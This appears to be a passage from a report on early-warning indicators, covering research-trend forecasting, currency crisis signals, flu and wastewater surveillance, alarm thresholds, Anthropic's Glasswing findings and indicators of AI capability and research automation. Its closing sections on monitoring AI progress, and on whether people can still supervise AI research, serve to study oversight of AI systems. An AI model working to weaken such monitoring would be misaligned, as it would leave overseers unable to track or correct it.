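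ETO has since replaced the formula with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, and reports large gains in predictive power. It tested the network on 20% of the clusters, which it had held back from training, but these came from the same years as the training data, 2015 to 2022. The test shows that the network can generalise to other clusters from the same period. It is weaker evidence that the network can predict future growth, because the patterns of growth may change.

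The map is also slow to show new subjects, whatever forecasting formula is used. ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters explains that ETO draws their boundaries using only papers that are at least 1,000 days old, and that it does not regularly add clusters between full updates, the latest in 2025. Until the next update, the software assigns papers on an entirely new subject to the older clusters they cite most, so the map can show that an existing topic is accelerating but does not show the new one separately.

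### Predicting connections between ideas

Another approach is to look for new combinations of existing ideas. In 2021, the Science4Cast competition asked entrants to predict which AI concepts researchers would soon study together (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, 2022). The organisers extracted about 64,700 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers published between 1992 and 2020. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract, which produced nearly 18 million links. Entrants received an earlier state of this network and had to rank 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely each was to become linked within a few years.

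One simple way to predict whether two concepts will become linked is to count the neighbours they already share. *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022), which describes a competition entry, mentions this as a standard technique. The best programs in the competition combined machine learning with hand-chosen features of this kind. Given a random pair that later became linked and a random pair that did not, the best programs ranked the linked pair higher up to 93% of the time. The figure was over 99.5% for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers.

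Those figures make the system seem more useful than it would be in practice, because only 1% to 3% of the pairs became linked. For example, a program with a score of about 93% might catch 80% of the true links and wrongly flag 10% of the other pairs. If 2% of the 10 million pairs became linked, it would produce 160,000 correct predictions and 980,000 false alarms, so only about 14% of its warnings would be right.

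Hindsight may have helped too. Krenn and colleagues ran numerous checks for leaked data, but they took their list of concepts from papers up to 2020, so the network for 2014 could include a term coined in 2018, though without any links. A link also shows only that two terms appeared together. Some of the best-connected "concepts" were phrases such as "real world" and "experimental result", and a correct prediction about one of those would not be very informative.

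A system called Augur comes closer to detecting a field before it has a name. It looks for groups of existing topics whose researchers are starting to collaborate faster, on the theory that new areas form in such groups. *Ontology Extraction and Usage in the Scholarly Knowledge Domain* (2020) reports that adding a structured catalogue of computer science topics improved Augur's forecasts of new areas by more than 30% on a measure combining false alarms and misses. The theory is plausible, but Augur would miss an advance made by one team working alone.

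### What papers can and cannot show about AI

Citations take time to appear because somebody has to read a paper, do new work and publish it, and databases then have to record it. Rahkovsky and colleagues assumed a delay of 150 days between publication and appearance in their data, and ETO's *Documentation* for the map advises caution about anything from the past one to two years. Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, remove some of the delay. Even so, Klavans and colleagues think their kind of model is unsuitable for forecasts less than two years ahead. Developers can release and replace several generations of frontier AI models in that time.

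Fast growth is also less informative in AI than in other fields. Krenn and colleagues found that the number of AI preprints per month was doubling about every 23 months, or growing about 44% a year. An AI topic that only kept pace with its field would easily pass the 8% threshold. Rahkovsky and colleagues accordingly forecast extreme growth for 161 of their 600 AI clusters, or 27%, compared with under 4% of all the clusters they assessed. With so many AI clusters flagged, the forecast doesn't help an official choose what to read.

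The Map of Science includes only public research, and its coverage of Chinese-language journals is incomplete. Leading developers now leave much of their most important work unpublished, so a decline in publications on a topic could mean either that researchers have abandoned it or that they have found it valuable enough to keep secret. Outsiders then need other sources, such as job advertisements and chip orders.

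Even a complete record of papers would measure researchers' attention rather than what AI systems can do. A topic may grow because it is cheap to study or easy to fund. A company can also produce new abilities by training a familiar kind of model with much more compute, without starting a new line of research. Growth in papers is better evidence of which topics researchers will be working on in three years than of what AI systems will be able to do by then.

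### Language models as scanners

Language models can reduce the labour of scanning. For *Horizon Scan 2024* (2024), the British Parliament's research office, POST, asked hundreds of experts about issues for the next five years and used AI to help process their answers. It identified over 100 major issues. Since late 2025, the Map of Science has used a multilingual language model to group papers into clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations, which should help with new papers that nobody has cited yet. In April 2026, ETO added cluster titles and summaries written by a Google Gemini model. A second automated pass rewords the summaries, and staff check some of them by hand for invented content.

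CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of an earlier Gemini model on a narrower task. The model summarised each paper in a sentence, then decided whether it concerned the development of large language models, the design and manufacture of chips, or neither. For language models, 88% of the papers it selected were relevant, and it found all the relevant papers in the test sample. For chips, 86% of the papers it selected were relevant, and it found 73% of the relevant ones. Papers on language models are rare, so the perfect score for finding them may rest on only a few examples.

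This is good performance at sorting papers into subjects that people have already named. Showing that a model can notice an unnamed subject is much harder. Text from 2025 shows which topics of 2020 became important, so asking a model trained on it to pick out those topics would repeat FUSE's problem with leaked information. A fair test needs either a model whose training data stop before the forecast date, or predictions recorded now and scored in a few years.

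For now, the best approach is probably to have software narrow the field and people judge what remains. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) argue in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions. They began with 34,387 clusters of papers that included work linked to the US Department of Defense. They kept those that were mostly about AI and heavily cited by other fields, aiming for at most 20 because they judged that a group of experts could not review more. The experts relied mainly on each cluster's list of central and highly cited papers, so some of the delay in the citation data carried over into their judgement.

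## When should an indicator sound an alarm?

False alarms and misses rarely do equal harm, although the critical success index, which the FUSE programme borrowed from weather forecasting, counts them as equally bad. A family that shelters from a tornado that never arrives loses an hour, far less than it might lose if a tornado struck without warning. Turning an indicator into an alarm requires a threshold, and a lower one catches more events but produces more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how well the indicator separates dangerous periods from calm ones, how common the event is, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

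### A warning system for currency crises

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's money faster than its central bank can buy it, until the exchange rate collapses or the bank runs short of foreign reserves. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed monitoring a set of monthly indicators, such as exports and share prices, to warn of such crises. Each indicator gives a signal when it crosses its own threshold, meaning that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

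To judge an indicator, they sort every past month in every country into one of four cells:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (good signal) | B (false alarm) |
| No signal | C (missed signal) | D (correct silence) |

Each letter stands for a number of months. A/(A+C) is the share of pre-crisis months in which the indicator gave a signal, and B/(B+D) is the share of calm months in which it did. Dividing the second share by the first gives the noise-to-signal ratio:

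noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B+D)] / [A/(A+C)]

An indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 1 signals as often in calm periods as before crises, so it carries no information. A lower ratio is better. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly. . . signals of currency crises* (Bespalova, 2015) points out that the ratio is the inverse of a signal's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 0.2 therefore means that a signal is five times as likely before a crisis as in a calm period.

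For each indicator, Kaminsky and her colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest ratio. They defined thresholds relative to each country's own history, so a signal might mean that a month was among the worst 10% the country had had. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, shows that with a 10% threshold, a fall in foreign reserves of about 9% over a year counted as a signal in Thailand, but in Mexico, where large losses were more common, it took a fall of nearly 50%. Relative thresholds stop a volatile country from setting off the alarm every few months, but Bespalova objects that they also give every country the same number of signals, however sound or fragile its economy is.

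The best indicator was overvaluation of the currency, measured by how far the inflation-adjusted exchange rate had risen above its trend. In the original results, which Edison reprints, it had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.19. Exports, share prices, output, and the money supply relative to foreign reserves scored between 0.42 and 0.52. Imports and bank deposits scored above 1, so their signals were slightly more common in calm periods than before crises.

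An indicator can have a low ratio and still miss many crises. Overvaluation gave at least one signal before 57% of them, while falling exports did so before 85%. An indicator that gave a single, correct signal in 25 years would have a perfect ratio of 0 but miss almost every crisis. Choosing thresholds by this ratio therefore favors strict ones. When Edison repeated the exercise, searching for thresholds that flagged between the most extreme 10% and 20% of months, most indicators ended up at the 10% limit.

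After an overvaluation signal, a currency crisis followed within 24 months 67% of the time, but the long window raised that figure considerably. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, put the base rate for currency crises at 27% to 29%, so more than a quarter of all months were followed by a crisis within two years. From odds of 28 to 72, a likelihood ratio of about 5 is enough to reach 67%. Banking crises were rarer, with 29 in their data against 87 currency crises, and one followed the same signal only 24% of the time. Reinhart and her colleagues also note that recurring patterns are harder to find when there are fewer crises to study.

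### How the system did on later crises

A threshold chosen to fit past crises will look good on those crises. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how much the system would have helped someone using it shortly before the 1997 Asian crisis. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995, combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis for each country, and compared the probabilities for later months with what happened. Their test covered 460 country-months (one country observed for one month), and a crisis followed 122 of them within two years.

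With the alarm set at a probability of 50%, the system gave six alarms. Five were right, but they covered only 4% of the pre-crisis months. With the alarm set at 25%, it gave 83 alarms, of which 52 were false, and it still missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the months without an alarm, which is better than guessing, but the likelihood ratio of an alarm was only about 1.7. The system was more useful for ranking countries by vulnerability, and its probabilities explained 28% of the variation in how severely they suffered in 1997. Two rival models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts.

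Edison's own test, on a larger group of countries, had similarly mixed results. In May and June 1997, six of Thailand's indicators were giving signals, and the country devalued its currency in July. Few of Indonesia's indicators were giving signals, but it then had one of the worst crises. The model was also poor at timing crises, and Edison recommends it as an aid to ordinary economic analysis, not a replacement.

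The definition of a crisis also caused a problem. The system counts a crisis when pressure on a currency is far above that country's average, measured in standard deviations. The 1997 collapse was so large that it raised both the average and the standard deviation. When Edison added the later data, Malaysia's five earlier crises no longer qualified and only 1997 remained. A very large event can therefore change which earlier events count as crises, which also changes the hit rates calculated from the old list.

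The International Monetary Fund (IMF) began tracking several such models in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2004) found that one model with a long horizon did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while two private-sector models with short horizons generally did badly. The comparison with analysts matters because an official who ignores an unreliable model will usually rely instead on somebody's opinion, which may be worse.

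More elaborate statistics have not clearly helped. Beutel (2018) found that machine learning added little to conventional models for predicting banking crises, and that the conventional models would have predicted the crisis of 2007 and 2008 in many countries using only earlier data. Yet *Predicting Sovereign Debt Crises* reports that the models that existed before 2008 failed to predict how severe and widespread that crisis would be. Both findings can be true, because a researcher in 2018 who withholds the data from 2008 from a model still knows, when choosing its variables, that credit booms and property prices turned out to matter.

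### Flu searches and sewage

A warning system can also fail because the relationship between the indicator and the event changes. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to appear, whereas Google could count searches within about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues compared 50 million common searches with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that together best matched those figures (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009).

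Flu Trends then missed the swine flu pandemic that began in spring 2009. Google revised the model, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). By February 2013 the estimates were more than double the CDC's.

Lazer and his colleagues give two main explanations. First, Google had fitted 50 million candidate searches to only 1,152 data points, so many would match the flu season by chance. Searches about high-school basketball also rise every winter, and although the developers removed such obvious cases, the model still partly detected winter rather than flu, which would explain why it did badly on a pandemic that began in spring. Second, Google kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting further searches to people who had typed in a symptom, and this altered how often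 people searched for the chosen terms. News coverage of flu may also have led healthy people to search for them.

An alarm set at a fixed level of Google Flu Trends would have gone off more and more easily over time. A simple projection from two-week-old CDC figures had smaller errors than Flu Trends, and combining the two reduced the errors further. The searches contained some information, but they worked best when someone kept correcting them against a slower, more reliable measure. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

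Wastewater monitoring avoids some of these problems. Infected people shed fragments of many viruses into the sewers whether or not they feel ill, see a doctor or search for their symptoms. In *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*, Peccia, Zulli and colleagues (2020) report that coronavirus levels in sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut, ran six to eight days ahead of positive tests during the first wave of COVID-19, when the tests were counted by the date officials reported them. The levels were at most two days ahead when the tests were counted by the date people took them, and one to four days ahead of hospital admissions. Most of the lead over reported tests therefore came from reporting delays, and it would shrink if officials reported tests faster or if the laboratory took several days to process the sludge.

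Testing sewage is more useful when nobody is testing patients. In 2022, British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London sewage although no doctor had reported a case of paralysis, and the health authorities offered young children in the city an extra dose of vaccine. The alarm threshold could be very low because polio was supposed to be absent. For a virus that is always circulating, officials have to decide how large a rise is worth acting on, when measurements also vary with rain, changes in the population and differences in how much virus people shed.

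### Continuing wars and new ones

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run a system that forecasts armed conflict. PRIO's *VIEWS* describes monthly predictions of how many people will die in conflicts that involve a government, from one to 36 months ahead. Earlier versions forecast only whether there would be a conflict. If a system defines a conflict as at least 25 deaths in a month, such forecasts don't distinguish 26 deaths from 5,000. *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) explains that predicting the number of deaths lets users judge how intense a conflict may become and choose their own thresholds.

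*ViEWS2020* reviewed the forecasts published between July 2018 and December 2019 and found that they compared well with earlier tests. For the next three years, the system predicted nearly constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, with some signs of falling risk in Cameroon and Mozambique. The three long wars continued, but an insurgency in northern Mozambique grew much worse in 2020. One case does not discredit a probabilistic forecast, but this one fits a wider pattern. In PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War*, forecasters say they have become far better at predicting that wars and peace will continue, but even sophisticated models still predict changes poorly.

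A system can score well without giving any warning. Suppose there are 100 countries, 20 of them at war, and each month one war ends and another begins somewhere else. A forecaster who always predicts no change is right about 98 countries and identifies 19 of the 20 wars, but misses every outbreak.

Outbreaks of war are harder to predict because the best evidence of fighting next month is fighting this month, and before a war starts there may be none. Forecasters have to rely more on conditions such as poverty, weak institutions and a large population. These help identify the countries at risk, but they change so slowly that they look almost the same in the month before a war as they did two years earlier. A few people may also make the decision to start fighting and keep it secret, as Grabo's Cold War cases showed. The ViEWS team therefore ran a competition in which researchers had to predict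 changes in the number of deaths, so that repeating last month's figure would earn no credit.

### Choosing a threshold from costs and base rates

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, is the general theory of such choices. A radar operator watching a noisy screen has to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft. The hit rate is the share of real aircraft that the operator reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of empty screens on which the operator reports one. An operator can raise the hit rate by reporting fainter blips, but will then also report aircraft on more empty screens. The theory separates how well the operator can tell aircraft from noise from how willing the operator is to say "aircraft".

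Bespalova applies this to the currency indicators, using data from 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. She asks for more than Kaminsky and her colleagues did, because a signal counts as correct only if the crisis comes after a fixed interval, such as one month. These are her results for overvaluation one month ahead:

| Alarm when overvaluation is at or above | Crises caught (of 76) | False alarms (in 6,144 calm months) | Share of alarms that were right |
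|---|---|---|---|
| 89th percentile | 23 | 712 | 3.1% |
| 80th percentile | 32 | 1,261 | 2.5% |
| 73rd percentile | 45 | 1,685 | 2.6% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A useless indicator gives a diagonal line, because its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, and a good one gives a curve that bends towards the top left corner. The area under the curve is the chance that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis month than in a randomly chosen calm one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Overvaluation scored 0.66 at predicting crises one month ahead. Of the eight indicators Bespalova examined, only four were reliably better than guessing at any fixed interval.

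The share of signals that were right fell from 67% to about 3% mostly because of the base rate. A crisis at some point in the next 24 months is fairly common, but a crisis in one particular month has a base rate of 1.2%. Even a much better indicator would perform poorly at such a low base rate, like the programs that predicted links between research concepts. Suppose an event has a base rate of 2%, and an alarm has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 1,000 periods, the alarm catches 18 of the 20 events but also goes off in 98 of the 980 periods without one. The chance of the event after an alarm is therefore 18/116, or 15.5%.

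Whether 15.5% is enough to justify a warning depends on the costs. Let p be the base rate, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a warning would have prevented. Someone who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible should warn when the probability of the event times M is greater than the probability of no event times F. Put in terms of odds, the rule is:

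warn if likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (F/M)

In the example, the likelihood ratio of the alarm is 90/10, or 9, and (1 − p)/p is 98/2, or 49. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 4.9, so it is right to warn. If a miss is only five times as bad, the ratio has to exceed 9.8, so the same indicator should not sound an alarm. An alarm that is wrong about 85% of the time can be a good alarm if responding to a false alarm does little harm and the event is bad enough. If nobody can do anything to reduce the harm from the event, M is zero and no alarm is worth giving.

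The same reasoning helps to choose between the thresholds in Bespalova's table. Moving from the 89th percentile to the 73rd catches 22 more crises and adds 973 false alarms, or about 44 for each extra crisis. The move is worthwhile only if missing a crisis does more than about 44 times as much harm as a false alarm. The average of 37 false alarms per crisis at the lower threshold understates this ratio, because it includes the crises that the higher threshold already caught with fewer false alarms each.

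Bespalova prefers the threshold with the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. That threshold is best only if a miss does about 81 times as much harm as a false alarm, an assumption the rule leaves unstated. The figure is the ratio of calm months to crises in her data. A finance ministry might accept it, but an investor who loses money with every unnecessary sale probably would not. Central Banking's *Bar should be lowered for early warnings on currency crises* reports on an IMF working paper that recommends catching more crises even if false alarms increase. This is sensible for an official who can respond by quietly examining the banks, but riskier if the response is public, because, as Bespalova notes, acting too early can itself set off a crisis.

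None of this protects against a change in the data. When Bespalova applied the 73rd-percentile threshold to the years from 1996, it caught 21 of 23 crises but also gave an alarm in 1,415 of 1,597 calm months (89%). An alarm that is almost always on will catch almost every crisis, so a hit rate means very little without a false-alarm rate.

Berg and Pattillo raise another problem with scoring. If a government sees a warning and prevents the crisis, the warning will count as a false alarm. A system that people trust and act on may therefore look worse than one they ignore.

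### Do people stop responding after false alarms?

Under the rule above, the harm from a false alarm is fixed. The harm is greater if each false alarm also makes people less likely to respond to the next alarm. Researchers call this warning fatigue or the cry-wolf effect, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Laboratory experiments do find an effect. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, some of them false. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, responding to about half of the alarms when half were true. If the staff of a warning office did the same with the alarm in the worked example, they would respond to about 15% of its alarms. The alarm would detect 90% of events, but the office would act on only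 about 14% of them.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found a weaker effect. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system whose false alarm rate varied between groups. They made worse decisions when the rate was very high or very low, and lowering it slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. This suggests that a warning office may gain more from stating its probabilities than from removing a few false alarms.

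Tornado warnings are a large natural test of whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, since about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the American Southeast and found little sign that false alarms had this effect. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter, and residents generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

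These studies measure different things. People may misreport what they did during a tornado warning, which is a reason to prefer casualty figures. However, areas with many false alarms may also differ in housing, terrain or storm type, and a statistical comparison may not account for all of those differences. A reasonable reading is that the public tolerates many false alarms when the danger is familiar and sheltering takes only a few minutes. That is weak evidence that people would tolerate them when the response is expensive, or when staff receive alarms all day while trying to do other work.

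### Too few events and too many alerts in AI

Economists could adjust their thresholds using more than 70 currency crises. The AI developments that matter most have no such record, so nobody can measure how often a proposed indicator would have warned of them. Smaller events, such as sudden jumps in what models can do, are a partial substitute, but there are few of those as well. If an indicator had risen before all three of three known jumps, that would be weak evidence of a high hit rate, because an indicator that catches only 37% of jumps would catch all three one time in 20.

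False-alarm rates are easier to estimate than detection rates, because they require only periods in which the event did not happen. A government office could apply its proposed alarm to each month of the past five years and count how often it would have gone off. If it would have gone off every second month, the threshold is probably too low for all but the least demanding responses. Anyone can carry out this test now, though it will not show whether the alarm would go off before a real event.

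Small disagreements about the base rate can also change the decision. Suppose an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. An analyst who puts the chance of the event at 2% a year should warn, since the required ratio is 4.9. A colleague who agrees on every observation but puts the chance at 0.5% should not, because the required ratio is then 19.9. It would help if offices that set thresholds for AI published the base rate they had assumed and how much worse they had assumed a miss to be than a false alarm, because outsiders could then argue about those numbers directly.

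Accurate alerts can also be too numerous to handle, as happened with software flaws in 2026. In April the AI developer Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a model unusually good at finding security flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the project had recorded 37,966 findings by 2 November, and that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 as fixed, or about 0.6%. The figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a highly critical review by the security company VulnCheck. The review counted 11,813 new findings and only 15 new fixes between early September and early November.

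The 0.6% figure makes the response look worse than it was, because most of the findings had not yet reached the maintainers, who look after the software and are often volunteers. About 4% of the roughly 5,100 confirmed flaws that had reached them were marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Glasswing* that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Anthropic had earlier reported that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Companies with large security teams could evidently act on many more alerts than volunteers could.

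Even so, checking the findings was a serious bottleneck. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. If it spread those reviews evenly over the six months since the launch, it checked about 230 a week, while new findings arrived that autumn at about 1,500 a week. Anthropic then released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. The company also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

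This moved the checking to people with even less time for it. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could track, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, and nine were still pending. That confirmation rate is far below the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic counts as true, though one project's results may not be typical. VulnCheck also cites the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure, but a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else had already found.

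When alerts arrive faster than people can check them, the effective threshold depends on how many they can check. A team that can examine 50 reports a week will examine 50 whether it receives 60 or 6,000. The order of the queue then matters more than its length, because a critical flaw in position 4,000 will go unexamined. An office that monitors AI would face the same limit if it collected every incident report and test result. It could set the threshold to produce roughly as many alerts as its staff can investigate properly, with the most serious ones first.

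## What makes a good indicator of AI capability or risk?

Putting alerts in the right order helps only if the indicators behind them carry information. For AI, a good indicator would meet five criteria:

- It is diagnostic, with a likelihood ratio well above or below 1.
- It is early enough for someone to respond.
- It is measurable, so two people who apply the definition get the same answer.
- It is hard to distort, so nobody can easily change the reading without changing the thing it stands for.
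- It is relevant to a decision, because some possible reading would lead somebody to act differently.

Improving an indicator on one criterion often makes it worse on another. Spending on data centres, for example, is an early sign but not a very diagnostic one, because companies would build them whenever investors were optimistic. Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that forecasters commonly use, and give compute trends and capital investment their highest grade for robustness, which measures whether a signal is consistent and independent, not how well it predicts. Specific predictions of when AGI will arrive, which most readers want, get the lowest grade.

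Indicators that are easier to measure tend to be less relevant. A labour ministry may want to know whether firms could run their accounts departments with half the staff, but researchers can more easily measure whether a model answers 500 accounting questions correctly. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton summarise an interview with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, who calls benchmarks "clean and contained", while real work is messy and open-ended. A test tidy enough to score easily leaves out much of what makes the job hard.

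The earliest information is usually the hardest for outsiders to check. A developer can test a new model months before releasing it, but typically announces scores only at release. Cotra suggests that companies publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. The public would then see scores earlier, but would still depend on the companies' own tests.

The right balance between early warning and clarity depends on the response. As in Ansoff's graduated response, an early, ambiguous sign is enough to justify a modest first step. Someone deciding whether to halt a training run needs a sign that the developer can't easily explain away, and may have to accept less notice to get it.

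### Canaries: milestones that unlock others

Miners once took canaries underground to warn them of unsafe air. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper, Cremer and Whittlestone use the word for an advance in AI that suggests many others may soon follow. They wanted more than surveys of experts provided. A survey can show that experts disagree about when an advance will come, but not why they disagree or what would change their minds (Cremer and Whittlestone, *Artificial Canaries*, 2021).

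One way to identify canaries, or early warning signs, starts with experts from several fields naming the milestones on the way to some transformative event. Mixed groups of experts then draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second more likely. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows.

For a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone chose "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as performing like an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. They interviewed 25 people, of whom 14 worked in machine learning or AI and 11 came from other fields, such as philosophy, cognitive psychology, mathematics and neuroscience. The interviewers asked what deep learning would never be able to do, and which of its limitations other people overlooked. They turned each limitation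 into a milestone, giving 34 in total, from grammar to conscious perception.

The map yielded two canaries. The first was symbol-like representations, the ability to break an input into separate abstract parts and reuse them. Someone who understands "the cup is on the table" can put any other object in the cup's place. Cremer and Whittlestone thought grammar, mathematical reasoning and forming concepts all depended on this. The second was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form the system can later retrieve and update. They expected it to help systems learn continuously and carry out plans in which the reward comes long after the action.

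For the trial, they drew the map themselves instead of convening experts, and they describe it as one of many possible. They warn that machine learning researchers may overrate their own specialities, while other experts may not know what current systems can do. A larger and more varied group would find more milestones but have more trouble agreeing on the arrows between them.

Another weakness of counting arrows is that the count depends on how finely the milestones are divided. The paper explains five arrows leading out of flexible memory. Two of them go to "continual learning" and "learning from dynamic data", which have almost the same definition and are justified by a single sentence. Merging the two would leave four arrows. Conversely, the milestone for symbol-like representations combines three of the original milestones, so it has the arrows of all three. The arrows are also unweighted,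 so five weak influences count for more than two strong ones.

The 2020 paper recommends building benchmarks for the canaries but does not define any, so nobody can date the arrival of either canary. Frontier models have clearly reached many of the other milestones. They write grammatical prose, follow the plot of a long story, answer open questions about pictures and prove theorems. According to the map, grammar and mathematical reasoning depended on symbol-like representations, but models acquired both without anyone first establishing that they had such representations, and researchers still disagree about how far they do. For grammar, there was no lead time, since GPT-3 was already writing fluent English in the year of the workshop.

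Flexible memory has partly arrived, but in a way that was not on the map. An AI agent can keep notes in a file, search them later and correct them, which fits the wording of the definition. But ordinary use does not change the model's internal numbers, so the model does not learn continuously in the way the experts probably had in mind. Agents have become good at long tasks anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a model released in early 2026 could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours. Anyone who thought agents would need continuous learning to handle long projects would have been surprised.

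One likely reason is that many of these abilities had a common cause. Developers trained similar kinds of model with more compute and more data, and several abilities improved together. The map linked abilities only to one another, so it could not show a common cause. One ability can still be an early sign of another with the same cause, but only if it reliably appears first.

The canaries were therefore more useful as a record of what experts thought was missing in 2020 than as alarms. To work as an alarm, a canary would need an observable test, such as "A model reads the manual for a new programming language once and uses the language correctly a week later, without rereading the manual or its own notes." One risk of being this exact, which Cremer and Whittlestone raise, is that a good list of key milestones could also help developers reach them.

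### Indicators that divide rival views

Another way to choose indicators is to start from a disagreement and look for observations that the two sides would predict differently. Sarma and colleagues do this with what they call cruxes, the disputed questions that drive people towards different forecasts. A table in their April 2026 report connects each indicator to a crux, with the exception of security, which they treat as a concern in its own right. In simplified form, it reads:

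| What to monitor | Question it bears on | "Current status" in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Can current methods produce general reasoning? | Well below experts on the most novel tests |
| Share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do | Could AI speed up its own development? | Large gains in programming, but people direct the research |
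| Productivity of workers and of the whole economy | How quickly do new capabilities change the economy? | Gains for some workers, nothing visible in national statistics |
| Cost of training runs, and whether capability keeps rising with it | Will larger training runs bring diminishing returns? | $100 million to $1 billion for a frontier run |
| Tests of hacking, biological and autonomous abilities | When does knowledge become the ability to act? | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

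The table shows what each piece of news is about. The first row is relevant to a sceptic who thinks current methods cannot reason. The third matters to someone who thinks businesses will adopt AI slowly, since a record on a reasoning test does not show that they will adopt it faster.

The status column is out of date, and one entry conflicts with the report's own text. The table lists frontier models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but an earlier chapter gives a score of roughly 85% for one of Google's models in February 2026. The error may have come from the language models that drafted most of the report, though people make this kind of mistake too.

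Events made other entries out of date. The table says that people still direct research strategy and come up with new hypotheses. In the same month, Anthropic described an experiment in which its agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses about how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best achievable, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who worked for roughly a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. So the entry is half right, but it doesn't show how much of this work agents had taken over. The links between indicators and questions should stay valid longer than the status entries, each of which needs a date.

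A bigger weakness is that the table lists things to monitor without saying which readings would favour which side. The second row, for example, concerns a dispute between people who expect AI to accelerate its own development and people who expect a shortage of compute to prevent this. Both groups could predict that AI systems will soon write nearly all the code at AI companies, and if they do, the share of code written by AI would not show who is right. They would differ more over how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed test score will fall.

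The remedy is to ask each side for its numbers beforehand. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks between 100 and 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters for detailed predictions six months, a year and five years ahead. Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra thinks the most flexible forecasting tool may be to have people make predictions, explain their reasoning and then compare their predictions with the results. Asking for predictions beforehand would also supply the ratings required for Pherson and Heuer's check.

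### Measuring AI research automation

The dispute over whether AI will speed up its own development may matter most for lead time, since a fast acceleration would leave less time to act on every other warning. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking any such acceleration. Some measure how much of the research AI systems do, and others measure whether people can still supervise the work.

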